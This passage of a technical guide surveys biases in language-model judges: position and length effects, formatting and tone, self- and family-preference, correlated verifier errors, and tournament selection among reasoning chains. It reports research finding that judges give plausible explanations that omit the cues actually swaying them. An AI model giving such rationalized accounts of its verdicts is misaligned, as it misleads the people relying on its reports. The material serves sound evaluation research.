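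A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would flip on 50% of pairs, so the median model was only slightly more consistent than chance. GPT-5.4 flipped more often than that, so position must systematically affect its verdicts. For a judge with both typical figures, a 45% flip rate and a 63% preference for the first story, the formulas give f₁ of about 36% and f₂ of about 10%, so most flips favoured the first story but some favoured the second.

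Some models avoided flipping by declining to choose. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but gave usable verdicts on only 55% of the pairs. DeepSeek V3.2 was one of the more biased judges in the audit but among the steadiest here, so a judge's record on one kind of text may not predict its record on another.

The audit and the story benchmark give such different results largely because the stories are so alike. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 judges on answers from about 40 models and found that verdicts were steadier when one model's answers were clearly better than the other's. They measured this gap by how far each model's win rate was from 50%, counting a flipped verdict as half a win for each side.

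Part of that relationship follows from the definition. If a judge flips on 80% of the pairs between two models, each model gets between 40% and 60% of the wins, so the measured gap has to be small even if one model is much better.

Position and similar cues mostly sway verdicts the judge is unsure of, and better evidence for this comes from judges that report their confidence. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested fast judges that give a probability for each answer without writing anything. Irrelevant changes to the prompt, including a swap of the answers, reversed 30% of the verdicts that a judge had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. These figures leave out two stronger cues, emotional tone and a citation on the better answer.

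Shi and colleagues also ruled out random variation as the main cause. The capable judges repeated their most common verdict in more than 85% of identical trials, and the best ones in more than 95%. But the direction of the bias could change with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured neither position on MT-Bench, but tended to favour the second answer on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks. Correcting for a judge's bias on one task could therefore increase it on another.

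Order mattered more when judges picked the best of three answers than the better of two. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the same answer in every order for 70% of pairs but only 34% of triples. For GPT-4o, the share fell from 76% to 68%. This is another reason to be wary of listwise prompts with weak judges.

Two conflicting chains always differ more than two edits of one story, because at most one of their answers can be right, but the judge may not see the difference. A judge that can solve the car problem will see a large gap in quality between the chains that answer 45 km/h and 40 km/h. If it can't solve the problem, it sees two fluent calculations of similar length and may flip its verdict about as often as it would on the stories.

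### What swapping the order achieves

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and accept the verdict only if it stays the same. Suppose a judge decides 60% of mixed pairs on content, with 90% accuracy, and picks the first chain in the other 40%. Suppose also that the correct chain comes first in half the pairs. The table shows the results for 100 mixed pairs.

| How the judge decides | Pairs | Right with one order | Result with both orders |
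|---|---|---|---|
| On content, correctly | 54 | 54 | 54 firm verdicts, all right |
| On content, wrongly | 6 | 0 | 6 firm verdicts, all wrong |
| By picking the first chain | 40 | 20 | 40 splits |

When the judge sees each of the 100 pairs in only one order, it is right 74% of the time, but we can't tell its lucky guesses from its considered verdicts. When it sees each pair in both orders, it gives the same verdict twice on 60 pairs, and 90% of those verdicts are right. Its verdict changes with the order on the other 40, which identifies them as undecided. If a coin toss settles those, 20 come out right and total accuracy is still 74%.

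The gain depends on how the system resolves the splits. If a stronger judge or the majority vote is right on 65% of them, total accuracy rises to 80%. Repeating the same judge in the same two orders would give the same 40 splits.

This judge would score 94% if the correct chain always came first and 54% if it always came second. RewardBench does list the better response first in every pair, so Norman and colleagues randomized the order before using it.

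Firm verdicts are less reliable if an undecided judge guesses at random instead of favouring one position. In the example, random guesses on the 40 undecided pairs would produce about 20 splits, 10 correct firm verdicts and 10 wrong ones. The judge would then give 80 firm verdicts, 80% of them right. Consistently picking the first chain is less harmful than guessing in this respect, because swapping the order reveals it every time.

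If a judge reports probabilities, the system can average them over the two orders. A judge that gives chain B a 90% chance of being right when B comes first and 40% when it comes second averages 65%, so the system picks B without needing a tie-break. With the fast judges, this removed position bias by construction and changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points. Averaging can only recover a preference the judge already has, so it wouldn't help on the 40 pairs in the example.

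### Nine ways of judging compared

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared a baseline judge, given a plain prompt, with eight other ways of running a judge. These used swapping the order of the answers, a rubric, reasoning before the verdict, a reference answer, votes among several runs or judges, and combinations of these. When swapping changed the verdict, the system recorded a tie.

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for five of the methods on LLMBar, where one response is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. The method in the last column combines swapping with a rubric and reasoning.

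| Judge | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reasoning first | Both orders | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 |

Judging each pair in both orders lowered every judge's score, mainly because of the scoring rule. If a judge's verdict changes with the order, the pair is scored as a tie, which counts as wrong because every LLMBar pair has a better response. A judge that sees only one order gets about half of these pairs right by luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 7.5 points, which suggests that its verdict changed on about 15% of pairs. It would then be right on about 89% of the rest, compared with 83.5% of all pairs when it sees a single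 order. For GPT-4o, the same estimate gives changed verdicts on 22% of pairs and 80% accuracy on the rest.

On MT-Bench, where people often call ties themselves, swapping didn't lower agreement with people. Combining it with a rubric and reasoning raised agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but barely changed it for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. Adding the rubric and reasoning also reduced Claude's ties from 32.8% of pairs with swapping alone to 12.5%.

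LLMBar is closer to a conflict between chains of reasoning, since one response is right. On that benchmark, having the judge reason before giving its verdict was the only one of the four methods that never lowered accuracy, which agrees with the Qwen3 results described earlier. Swapping the order of the responses is still useful for such conflicts, but if the two verdicts differ, the result should count as "cannot tell" and go to a fallback.

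### Length

Swapping the order of two chains can't reveal a judge's preference for longer ones, because the swap doesn't change their lengths. Norman and colleagues tested for this preference by correlating each judge's verdicts with the difference in length between the responses. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. The researchers conclude that the preference has shrunk greatly since 2023, at least with the one prompt they used.

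A correlation near zero is hard to interpret, though. Longer answers are often more complete, so a fair judge might well prefer them somewhat more often. A judge that ignored both length and completeness would also show a correlation near zero.

Soumik separated the effect of length from that of content. In 50 pairs, a model expanded a response to nearly three times its length without adding any facts, so a fair judge should call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. In another 25 pairs, a program cut off the end of a complete answer, so the longer version was better.

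| Judge | Preference for the padded version |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

All five judges preferred the complete answer to the shortened one at least 88% of the time, so they could recognize completeness, but three also rewarded padding. The padding result contradicts a general claim that length bias has disappeared. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest preference for padding in this test, yet its correlation in the audit was only 0.0011. The padded pairs test length bias more directly than the audit does because they hold the content roughly constant.

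Newer judges seem to penalize padding rather than reward it. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, all five language-model judges from 2026 penalized padding on the better answer, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. The prompt included an instruction to ignore length, but this evidently didn't stop length from affecting the verdicts.

A judge that prefers longer or shorter chains of reasoning could be misled, because a correct chain may be long from checking its result and an incorrect one because the solver was lost. Where length varies a lot, developers can test their judge by padding some correct chains with harmless repetition and counting how many verdicts change.

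### Formatting, tone and citations

Formatting swayed most of Soumik's judges more than length did. The test paired a plain-prose response with the same content in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists. On the same scale, the preference for the formatted version was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

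Some preference for formatting would be reasonable, since it can make a text easier to read. But on a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people are too few for a precise comparison, though the gap is wide for most of the judges. Reasoning before the verdict reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

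When the chains come from different solvers and so differ in style, a program can strip out headings, bold text and bullet points before the model judges them. This takes little compute and leaves the mathematics intact.

Tone also has a large effect. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical fast judge's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Ordinary language-model judges were affected too, those of 2026 at least as much as those of 2024. However, both answers in these pairs were correct and the better one was only clearer, so an emotional rewrite may have removed the difference between them. Solvers also rarely write angry derivations. The result is therefore more a general warning about judges than an estimate of how often tone would decide a conflict.

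Confident wording, which is common in chains of reasoning, can sway a judge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues list it among their twelve biases, as when a response states that 0.11 is "undoubtedly" greater than 0.9. Another is a tendency to favour the second response when a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" appears between the two, as though the second corrected the first. Reasoning models often write such phrases, so a prompt should mark clearly where each chain begins and ends.

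Adding an invented citation to an answer used to make judges more likely to prefer it, but now tends to make them less likely to. A typical fast judge's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was added to the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was added to the better one. Distrusting an implausible reference may be sensible, but the judge was still basing its verdict on the reference rather than the answer.

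### When the stronger solver is wrong

Solvers differ in how convincingly they write, as well as in how often they are right. In 2024, Stephan and colleagues examined how this affects verdicts on mathematics problems. They used each of eight open models as both solver and judge, four with more than 30 billion parameters and four with fewer than 10 billion. The problems came from AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra questions), GSM8K and MATH. Every judge reasoned before giving its verdict and saw each pair in both orders. The table gives each judge's accuracy on mixed pairs, in percent.

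| Judge | AQUA-RAT | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 72B | 73.1 | 85.7 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.6 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 68.7 | 76.8 | 71.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63.3 | 65.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.7 | 57.9 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 58.0 | 54.2 | 54.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 54.5 | 59.6 | 56.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 52.5 | 55.5 | 50.9 |

The small judges did barely better than chance. Only Qwen 2 72B's choices were reliably more accurate than the better solver's answers. The larger judges were much better at identifying the stronger solver than at judging individual problems, because the former takes only a slight tendency to favor that solver across many problems.

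Judges' accuracy on mixed pairs, where one solver was right and the other wrong, depended heavily on which solver was right. Across pairs of solvers, the difference in their overall scores explained more than 69% of the variation in the judge's accuracy on these problems. When the weaker solver was right, judges tended to side with the stronger solver's wrong answer. The same problem arises when the minority answer is correct.

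Stephan and colleagues suspected that the judges were responding to writing style, and ran two experiments to check. In the first, they swapped the final answers of the two chains and left the working unchanged. The four larger judges kept their verdict in 71% to 79% of cases. In the second, they replaced every number with an X and told the judges to consider only the reasoning. The judges still picked the same chain in 45% to 63% of cases, and in most of the rest they changed their verdict or gave no usable one.

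These results don't establish that style was responsible. If someone changed the last line of chain B from 40 to 45 km/h, a judge that had followed the working would have good reason to keep preferring B. Masking the numbers is a harsher test, but a reader can still see that chain A averages two speeds while chain B divides the total distance by the total time. Among masked cases with a usable verdict, the judges kept their choice in 55% to 68%, where 50% would be chance. That is a fairly weak tendency, and sound judgments of method could account for some of it.

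A third experiment has a similar weakness. A simple program that saw only which words the chains contained predicted the judges' verdicts about 60% of the time. The words may have swayed the judges, but they may also have indicated which chain came from the stronger solver, which was usually right. Judges may also have favoured the stronger solver because strong solvers' mistakes are harder to spot, as the experiments on solver strength showed.

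Later judges depend less on such clues. The best judges of 2026 choose correctly in about 95% of JudgeBench's pairs, where differences in style offer little help. Reputation also has little effect on their verdicts. When the prompt in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* attributed the worse answer to a famous model, none of the five judges from 2026 reached the study's threshold for bias, which was 5 in 100 verdicts changed beyond chance. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024.

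The same study put a flaw in the better answer's reasoning but kept its conclusion. A typical fast judge then lowered the probability it gave that answer by 0.83. So even judges that write no explanation can respond strongly to bad reasoning, at least when the flaw is deliberate and the other answer is sound.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A judge that picks chain A because it came first won't give that as its reason. It will probably write that A is clear and direct. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied how far such explanations follow irrelevant cues. Their judges compared pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by an older program that copies sentences from the source. The texts stayed the same across five labeling conditions: no labels, true labels, swapped labels, an official-looking badge that carried no information, and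 swapped labels followed by the true ones.

False labels and empty badges changed both the verdicts and the explanations. The study also compares explanations in cases where the verdict stayed the same, to see whether the judge's description of a text shifts towards the text's label. If it does, the explanation is partly a rationalization, meaning a plausible account that leaves out what influenced the judge. Tapwal and colleagues note a similar finding from earlier work on reasoning models, which often follow a hint to reach an answer without mentioning it.

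A judge's explanation is therefore poor evidence that the judge was unbiased. It can still be useful if it makes a claim that a reader can check, rather than only praising a chain's clarity. For example, a reader can check whether "Attempt A gives both speeds equal weight, but the car spends twice as long at 30 km/h" is true, whatever led the judge to write it.

Tapwal and colleagues reduced the effect of labels by having the judge first write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, which it couldn't edit afterwards. It then scored the summaries from the notes alone and ranked them by score. A judge of conflicting chains could similarly record the result of checking each step before comparing the chains. This makes it harder for the judge to adjust its reasons to fit a preference, but a mistake in the notes would carry through to the verdict.

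Some cues, such as order and length, can't be left out of the prompt, but you can find out whether they influenced a verdict by changing them and judging the pair again.

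## Preference for its own reasoning, and errors the judge shares with the solver

A developer can swap the order of two chains or strip out their formatting, but can't so easily change what the judge learned in training. That matters most when the judge wrote one of the chains, or is closely related to the model that did. Suppose a model writes chain A, which averages the two speeds, and then picks it over another model's correct chain B. There are three possible reasons:

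- **Self-preference:** the judge favours chain A because it is the judge's own text.
- **Family preference:** the judge favours text from related models, such as other Qwen models if it is a Qwen model itself.
- **A shared error:** the judge treats averaging the speeds as valid, which is also why it wrote chain A.

One way to tell self-preference from a shared error is to show the judge the same mistake in an unrelated model's words. If it picks that chain just as often as the original, authorship made no difference and the error is a shared one. When the judge wrote both chains, self-preference gives it no reason to choose one over the other, but a shared error can still affect its verdict.

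### Preference or quality

Research on self-preference began with open-ended text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by the other models and by people. The judges tended to favour their own. If two models had agreed on quality, their average preferences for their own summaries in head-to-head comparisons would have added up to 1, but for each pair the total was higher.

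The researchers suspected that the judges recognized their own writing. GPT-4 could pick out its own summary 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model recognized its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. This is consistent with recognition causing the preference but doesn't prove it, since the training may have changed the judges in other ways.

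The main objection is that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, multiple-choice and programming problems, which have correct answers, unlike summaries. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On MATH-500, when one of the two answers was correct and the other wrong, and Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own, its answer was correct 96.6% of the time.

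The objection is therefore largely right about strong models, but the 96.6% is weak evidence of how well Qwen judged. When Qwen's own answer was wrong, it still picked that answer 86% of the time. Together these figures imply that Qwen was the correct solver in about 96% of the mixed pairs, so it would have scored about as high by always picking its own answer.

### Comparison with another model's mistake

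Even the 86% doesn't prove self-preference. A judge that got the problem wrong probably finds it hard, and might accept any model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. They then calculated

excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

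In both cases the alternative is the same correct answer. The table gives the first probability and the excess for six judges, in percentage points.

| Judge | MATH-500: picks own wrong answer | MATH-500: excess | MMLU: picks own wrong answer | MMLU: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1 | 20.0 | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 49.1 | 12.4 | 67.6 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.7 | −2.8 | 60.0 | 12.9 |
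| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4 | −3.8 | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9 | −4.7 | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7 | 1.4 | 43.2 | 0.9 |

The starting figure for Qwen2.5 72B is lower than the 86% Chen and colleagues reported, probably in part because this study averages the judge's probabilities, while they counted its verdicts.

Across all the experiments, only about a tenth of the apparent self-preference remained. The control also weakens the original evidence from news summaries. When GPT-4's summary was the worse one, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points *less* likely to pick it than to pick another model's inferior summary. (GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse.)

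Judges varied widely around the average of one tenth. Some had no excess or a negative one, while the largest Qwen model kept about 20 points on both benchmarks in the table. Its MATH-500 figure comes from only 20 problems, but its MMLU figure, from 50, is almost the same. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only wrong answers identical to the judge's own and got similar though noisier results, so agreement with a familiar answer doesn't seem to explain all of the remaining excess.

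It is less clear whether reasoning before the verdict makes judges favour themselves less. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to back their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent after they subtracted the preference for other models' wrong answers, and Qwen judges seemed to favour themselves more when they reasoned first. Those judges were ordinary models that reasoned on request, so the result may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

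### Recent judges

Current models still rate their own answers more highly than other models do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges showed this preference, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest.

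The judges ranked the same answers, so the objection about quality doesn't apply. The result could still come from shared errors, or from a shared idea of what a good answer contains. A model that wrongly believes a certain drug is the best treatment will recommend it, and will then overrate answers that recommend it. It might overrate them even if another model had written them.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality differently and found that not every model favours itself. They used pairs of chatbot responses whose scores, averaged over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, differed by at most 0.25 on a 10-point scale. They measured how often each of 20 judges picked its own response in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it picked a given response in both orders when other models had written both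 responses.

Eight judges favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own response in both orders 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. The scores that defined equal quality were uncertain, since GPT-5 and Gemini agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66).

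Yang and colleagues had strongly biased judges choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. This method is less useful for conflicting chains of reasoning, where only correctness should count. A developer whose judge also writes some of the chains can measure the direction and size of any preference by repeating Roytburg and colleagues' test on problems with known answers.

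### Authorship labels

Telling a judge that it wrote a text can change its verdict, even if it didn't write the text. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary was labeled as their own on one of two sets of articles. The labels had no clear effect on the other set.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the effect of writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The models then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. When selections weren't labelled as the judge's own or another model's, most models gave their own higher scores on average. After adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the difference was 0.003 points excluding two judges that gave nearly everything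 the same scores, and 0.18 points including them.

The researchers then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. They described each as "your own selection" in some trials and as the work of "another language model" in others. Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, regardless of which model had made them. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised scores for selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered scores for those labelled as another model's. Most of the other judges did both.

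Naming the model that wrote an answer has a different effect from labelling the answer "your own". When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. A judge may not connect its own model name with itself, or it may respond to the other models' reputations.

None of these experiments used problems with a single right answer, where a visible mistake might influence the judge more than a label would. Still, the neutral labels A and B in the earlier prompt avoid the risk without any extra work.

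### Model families

A Qwen judge may prefer Qwen responses because they come from its own family or because they are better. To distinguish these explanations, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how often judges from different families picked the same family's responses. The study used four older families of open models and 194 chatbot prompts. Each family supplied one model to write responses and another to judge, so no model judged its own text. Every judge saw every pair of responses in both orders.

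The table shows the percentage win rate of each family's responses, counting a changed verdict as half a win for each side. The differences are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Family of the response | Judge from the same family | Judges from other families | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
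| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |

With the responses held fixed, Qwen and Yi judges favor their own families equally. Simply comparing how each judge treated its own family and the others would misleadingly give Qwen a preference of 16 points and Yi none, because Qwen's responses were the best and Yi's the worst.

Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from related models. The judges gave each token of a related model's text roughly twice the probability they gave each token of an unrelated model's. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the statistical effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61%. That doesn't prove that predictable wording caused the preference, since related models may also have similar standards for a good response.

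### How much a judge improves a solver

Preferences matter here mainly if they make the returned answers less accurate. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* measures this with a quantity called verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − solver's accuracy

In the earlier example, the solver was right 60% of the time and 82% of the accepted answers were correct, a gain of 22 points. If the same verifier accepted 95% of its own correct chains and 70% of its own incorrect ones, only 67% of the accepted answers would be correct, a gain of 7 points.

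The gain predicts how much results improve when a solver keeps writing new chains until the verifier accepts one. In tests of 144 combinations of solver and verifier, these predictions became more accurate as the number of attempts rose from three to ten.

The full study covered 37 models and nine benchmarks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. Gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers, larger when it judged answers from other models in its family, and largest when it judged answers from other families. Better solvers improved more as judges of other families' answers, but not as judges of their own. They also accepted more of the wrong answers produced by themselves or by other models in their family.

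Judging their own answers brought almost no gain for the newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* suggests that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of solutions by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can detect, it will mostly find its remaining answers convincing when it judges them.

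This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything and the four families differ in many other ways. Some of the apparent benefit of judging other families also comes from the weaker solvers among them, whose errors are more frequent and, as described earlier, easier to spot. A strong model that judges itself has less room to improve, because the gain can't exceed the solver's error rate. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the gain is at most 10 percentage points.

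Another result supports the idea of shared errors more directly. When the judge and solver came from different families, gains were lower if their solutions had more similar embeddings, because the judge accepted more wrong answers. Gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in tasks that depend on recalling facts. You can check a completed sudoku without being able to solve it, but you generally need to know a fact to check it.

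A developer can compare candidate judges most fairly by running several on the same solver's chains and measuring how much each improves accuracy. A judge from another model family is a good first choice, but a weak one can still judge worse than the solver itself.

### Agents that check their own work

Self-checking can work better when the model can get new evidence. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten AI agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands, in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* These agents can get new evidence by running their program, inspecting the files it produces and writing tests. The researchers recreated the state of the computer when each agent first had a complete solution, ran the benchmark's official tests on it, and compared the results with those of the agent's own checks.

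The agents almost always checked their work. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, but the checks caught only 61.4% of the wrong solutions. When an agent found no error, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time.

The 51.5% understates how well the checks worked, because most of the first solutions were wrong. The agents' checks passed 90.3% of correct solutions but also passed about 39% of incorrect ones. Combined with the 51.5%, these rates imply that only about 31% of the first solutions were correct. The verifier gain is therefore roughly 20 points, far more than the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models achieved by rereading their own answers. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but the agents' ability to run something probably accounts for much of the difference.

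The final solutions were also 25.4 points more accurate than the first ones, even though the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. The errors they missed may include many that a program and its test share. An agent that misunderstands a requirement can write a test with the same misunderstanding, and its program will pass that test.

### Why repeated checks don't multiply reliability

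Requiring an answer to pass several checks helps less when the checks share the same error. If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers, five independent checks would all accept a wrong answer only 0.2⁵ = 0.032% of the time. But if the verifier accepts chain A because it treats averaging as valid, it will probably do so all five times.

Han (2026) analyzes such cases in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Let p be the share of the solver's answers that are correct, and suppose for now that the checks never reject a correct answer. For each wrong answer, let a be the probability that a single check accepts it. This probability can vary between wrong answers, but repeated checks of the same answer are independent given a. A wrong answer therefore passes all k checks with probability aᵏ.

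Let m_k be the average of aᵏ over all the wrong answers. Correct answers that pass make up a share p of all the answers, and wrong answers that pass make up a share (1 − p)m_k. Therefore

share correct among answers that pass k checks = p / (p + (1 − p) m_k)

If 1,000 answers are correct and 1,000 are wrong, p is 0.5. If every wrong answer has the same 20% chance of passing each check, 200 pass the first check, 40 pass the second and 8 pass the third. After five checks, m₅ is 0.00032 and 99.97% of the remaining answers are correct.

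Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 wrong answers pass every check, while each of the other 900 has an 11.1% chance of passing one. The average is still 20%, so 200 wrong answers again pass the first check. But 111 pass the second and 101 the third, because the same 100 always remain. After five checks, m₅ is just over 0.1 and only 91% of the remaining answers are correct.

| Number of checks | Correct if all wrong answers are equally detectable (%) | Correct if one wrong answer in ten fools every check (%) |
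|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 2 | 96.2 | 90.0 |
| 3 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| 5 | 99.97 | 90.9 |
| 10 | more than 99.9999 | 90.9 |

A single check has the same error rate in both cases, so that rate can't show which case applies. In the second case, the first two checks provide nearly all of the benefit. If a share b of the wrong answers passes every check, accuracy can't exceed p / (p + (1 − p)b), however many checks the system runs.

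Han also proves that whenever the chance of acceptance varies between wrong answers, each extra check adds less evidence than the one before, because the errors that survive are the ones the verifier is most likely to accept. This holds even if no error passes every check. In one of his calculations, half the answers are correct, the average false acceptance rate is 30%, and the chance of acceptance varies smoothly between wrong answers. Ten checks then give 98.2% accuracy, while the assumption of independence predicts 99.9994%, so the true error rate is about 3,000 times the predicted one. These calculations and simulations show how far the independence assumption can mislead, but they don't measure how large the blind spots of real judges are.

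Real verifiers also reject some correct answers, so extra checks can lower accuracy. Suppose each check in the second case above independently accepts a correct answer 90% of the time. Accuracy among the answers that pass rises from 82% after one check to 88% after two, but falls to 86% after five and 78% after ten, because each check removes a tenth of the remaining correct answers while the 100 undetectable wrong ones stay. Han shows that this can happen even when a single check is clearly useful.

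Developers can test for the problem by having the judge check known wrong answers twice. If the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers, two independent checks would both accept 4% of them. In the example with undetectable errors, both would accept 11%. The wrong answers must come from the solver that the system will use, since a judge may easily catch another model's mistakes. Two verdicts per answer are enough to reveal the correlation but not the maximum accuracy, because it takes many more to distinguish an error that always passes from one that passes nine times in ten.

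A judge may miss some errors because of how the chain is presented. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. Giving the judge a chain in a new conversation, without saying who wrote it, could let it catch some mistakes that it would miss when reviewing its own previous reply. This won't help if the judge believes that averaging the speeds is valid.

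### Panels of judges

A panel of different models should share fewer errors than one model asked repeatedly, but the errors still overlap. Han cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading judges from seven model families together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Better ways of combining the votes didn't close the gap.

A standard formula shows how this can happen. If every pair of judges' errors has the same correlation ρ, then n judges are worth

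n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two if ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3. The overlap doesn't require a common developer, because models learn from much of the same text and tend to find the same problems hard.

In tests by Awuni and colleagues, changing which model families were on the judging panel altered 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel balanced across the four families. If most of the judges are related to one solver, that solver has an advantage whenever its chain conflicts with another's. Shared errors also limit rules that accept a proof only when several judges approve it.

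A second judge is therefore most useful if it catches errors that the first one misses, which may matter more than its overall accuracy. If one judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and another accepts 30%, both will accept the same wrong answer 6% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if the second accepts every wrong answer that the first accepts. Developers can measure this overlap on wrong answers from their own solver before paying for more judges.

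A check that doesn't rely on a model's opinion may share even fewer errors with the solver. For the car problem, a program can compare the travel times as described earlier. It would reject 45 km/h however many models found chain A convincing, unless whoever wrote the program had made the same mistake.

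## Choosing among many chains, and when a verdict may overturn the majority

A system that judges between conflicting chains often has more than two to choose from. Sixteen chains form 120 pairs, so practical methods compare only some of these pairs and then combine the verdicts into one choice. If that choice differs from the most common answer, the system also needs a rule for which to return.

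### Tournaments

A knockout tournament, in which the loser of each comparison drops out, uses the fewest comparisons. Sixteen chains need only 15, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the right answer. If only one chain is correct and the judge picks it 80% of the time in each comparison, it survives all four rounds 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

Singh and colleagues, whose comparison of separate and paired ratings came up earlier, designed a tournament called V1-Infer in which a chain can lose a comparison and still win overall. The judge rates both chains in a pair from 1 to 10. If the ratings are r_i and r_j, the comparison has the weight

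w_ij = max( |r_i − r_j| / 9, 0.1 )

A 9–4 result therefore counts five times as much as a 6–5 result, because the method treats a wide gap as a sign that the judge is confident. The minimum of 0.1 matters only when the ratings are equal, since a gap of 1 already gives 0.11. Each chain's score is its weighted win rate against the opponents it has met:

score_i = Σ_j w_ij v_ij / Σ_j w_ij

Here v_ij is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. (The paper's text lists these values in the opposite order, but its algorithm uses this one.)

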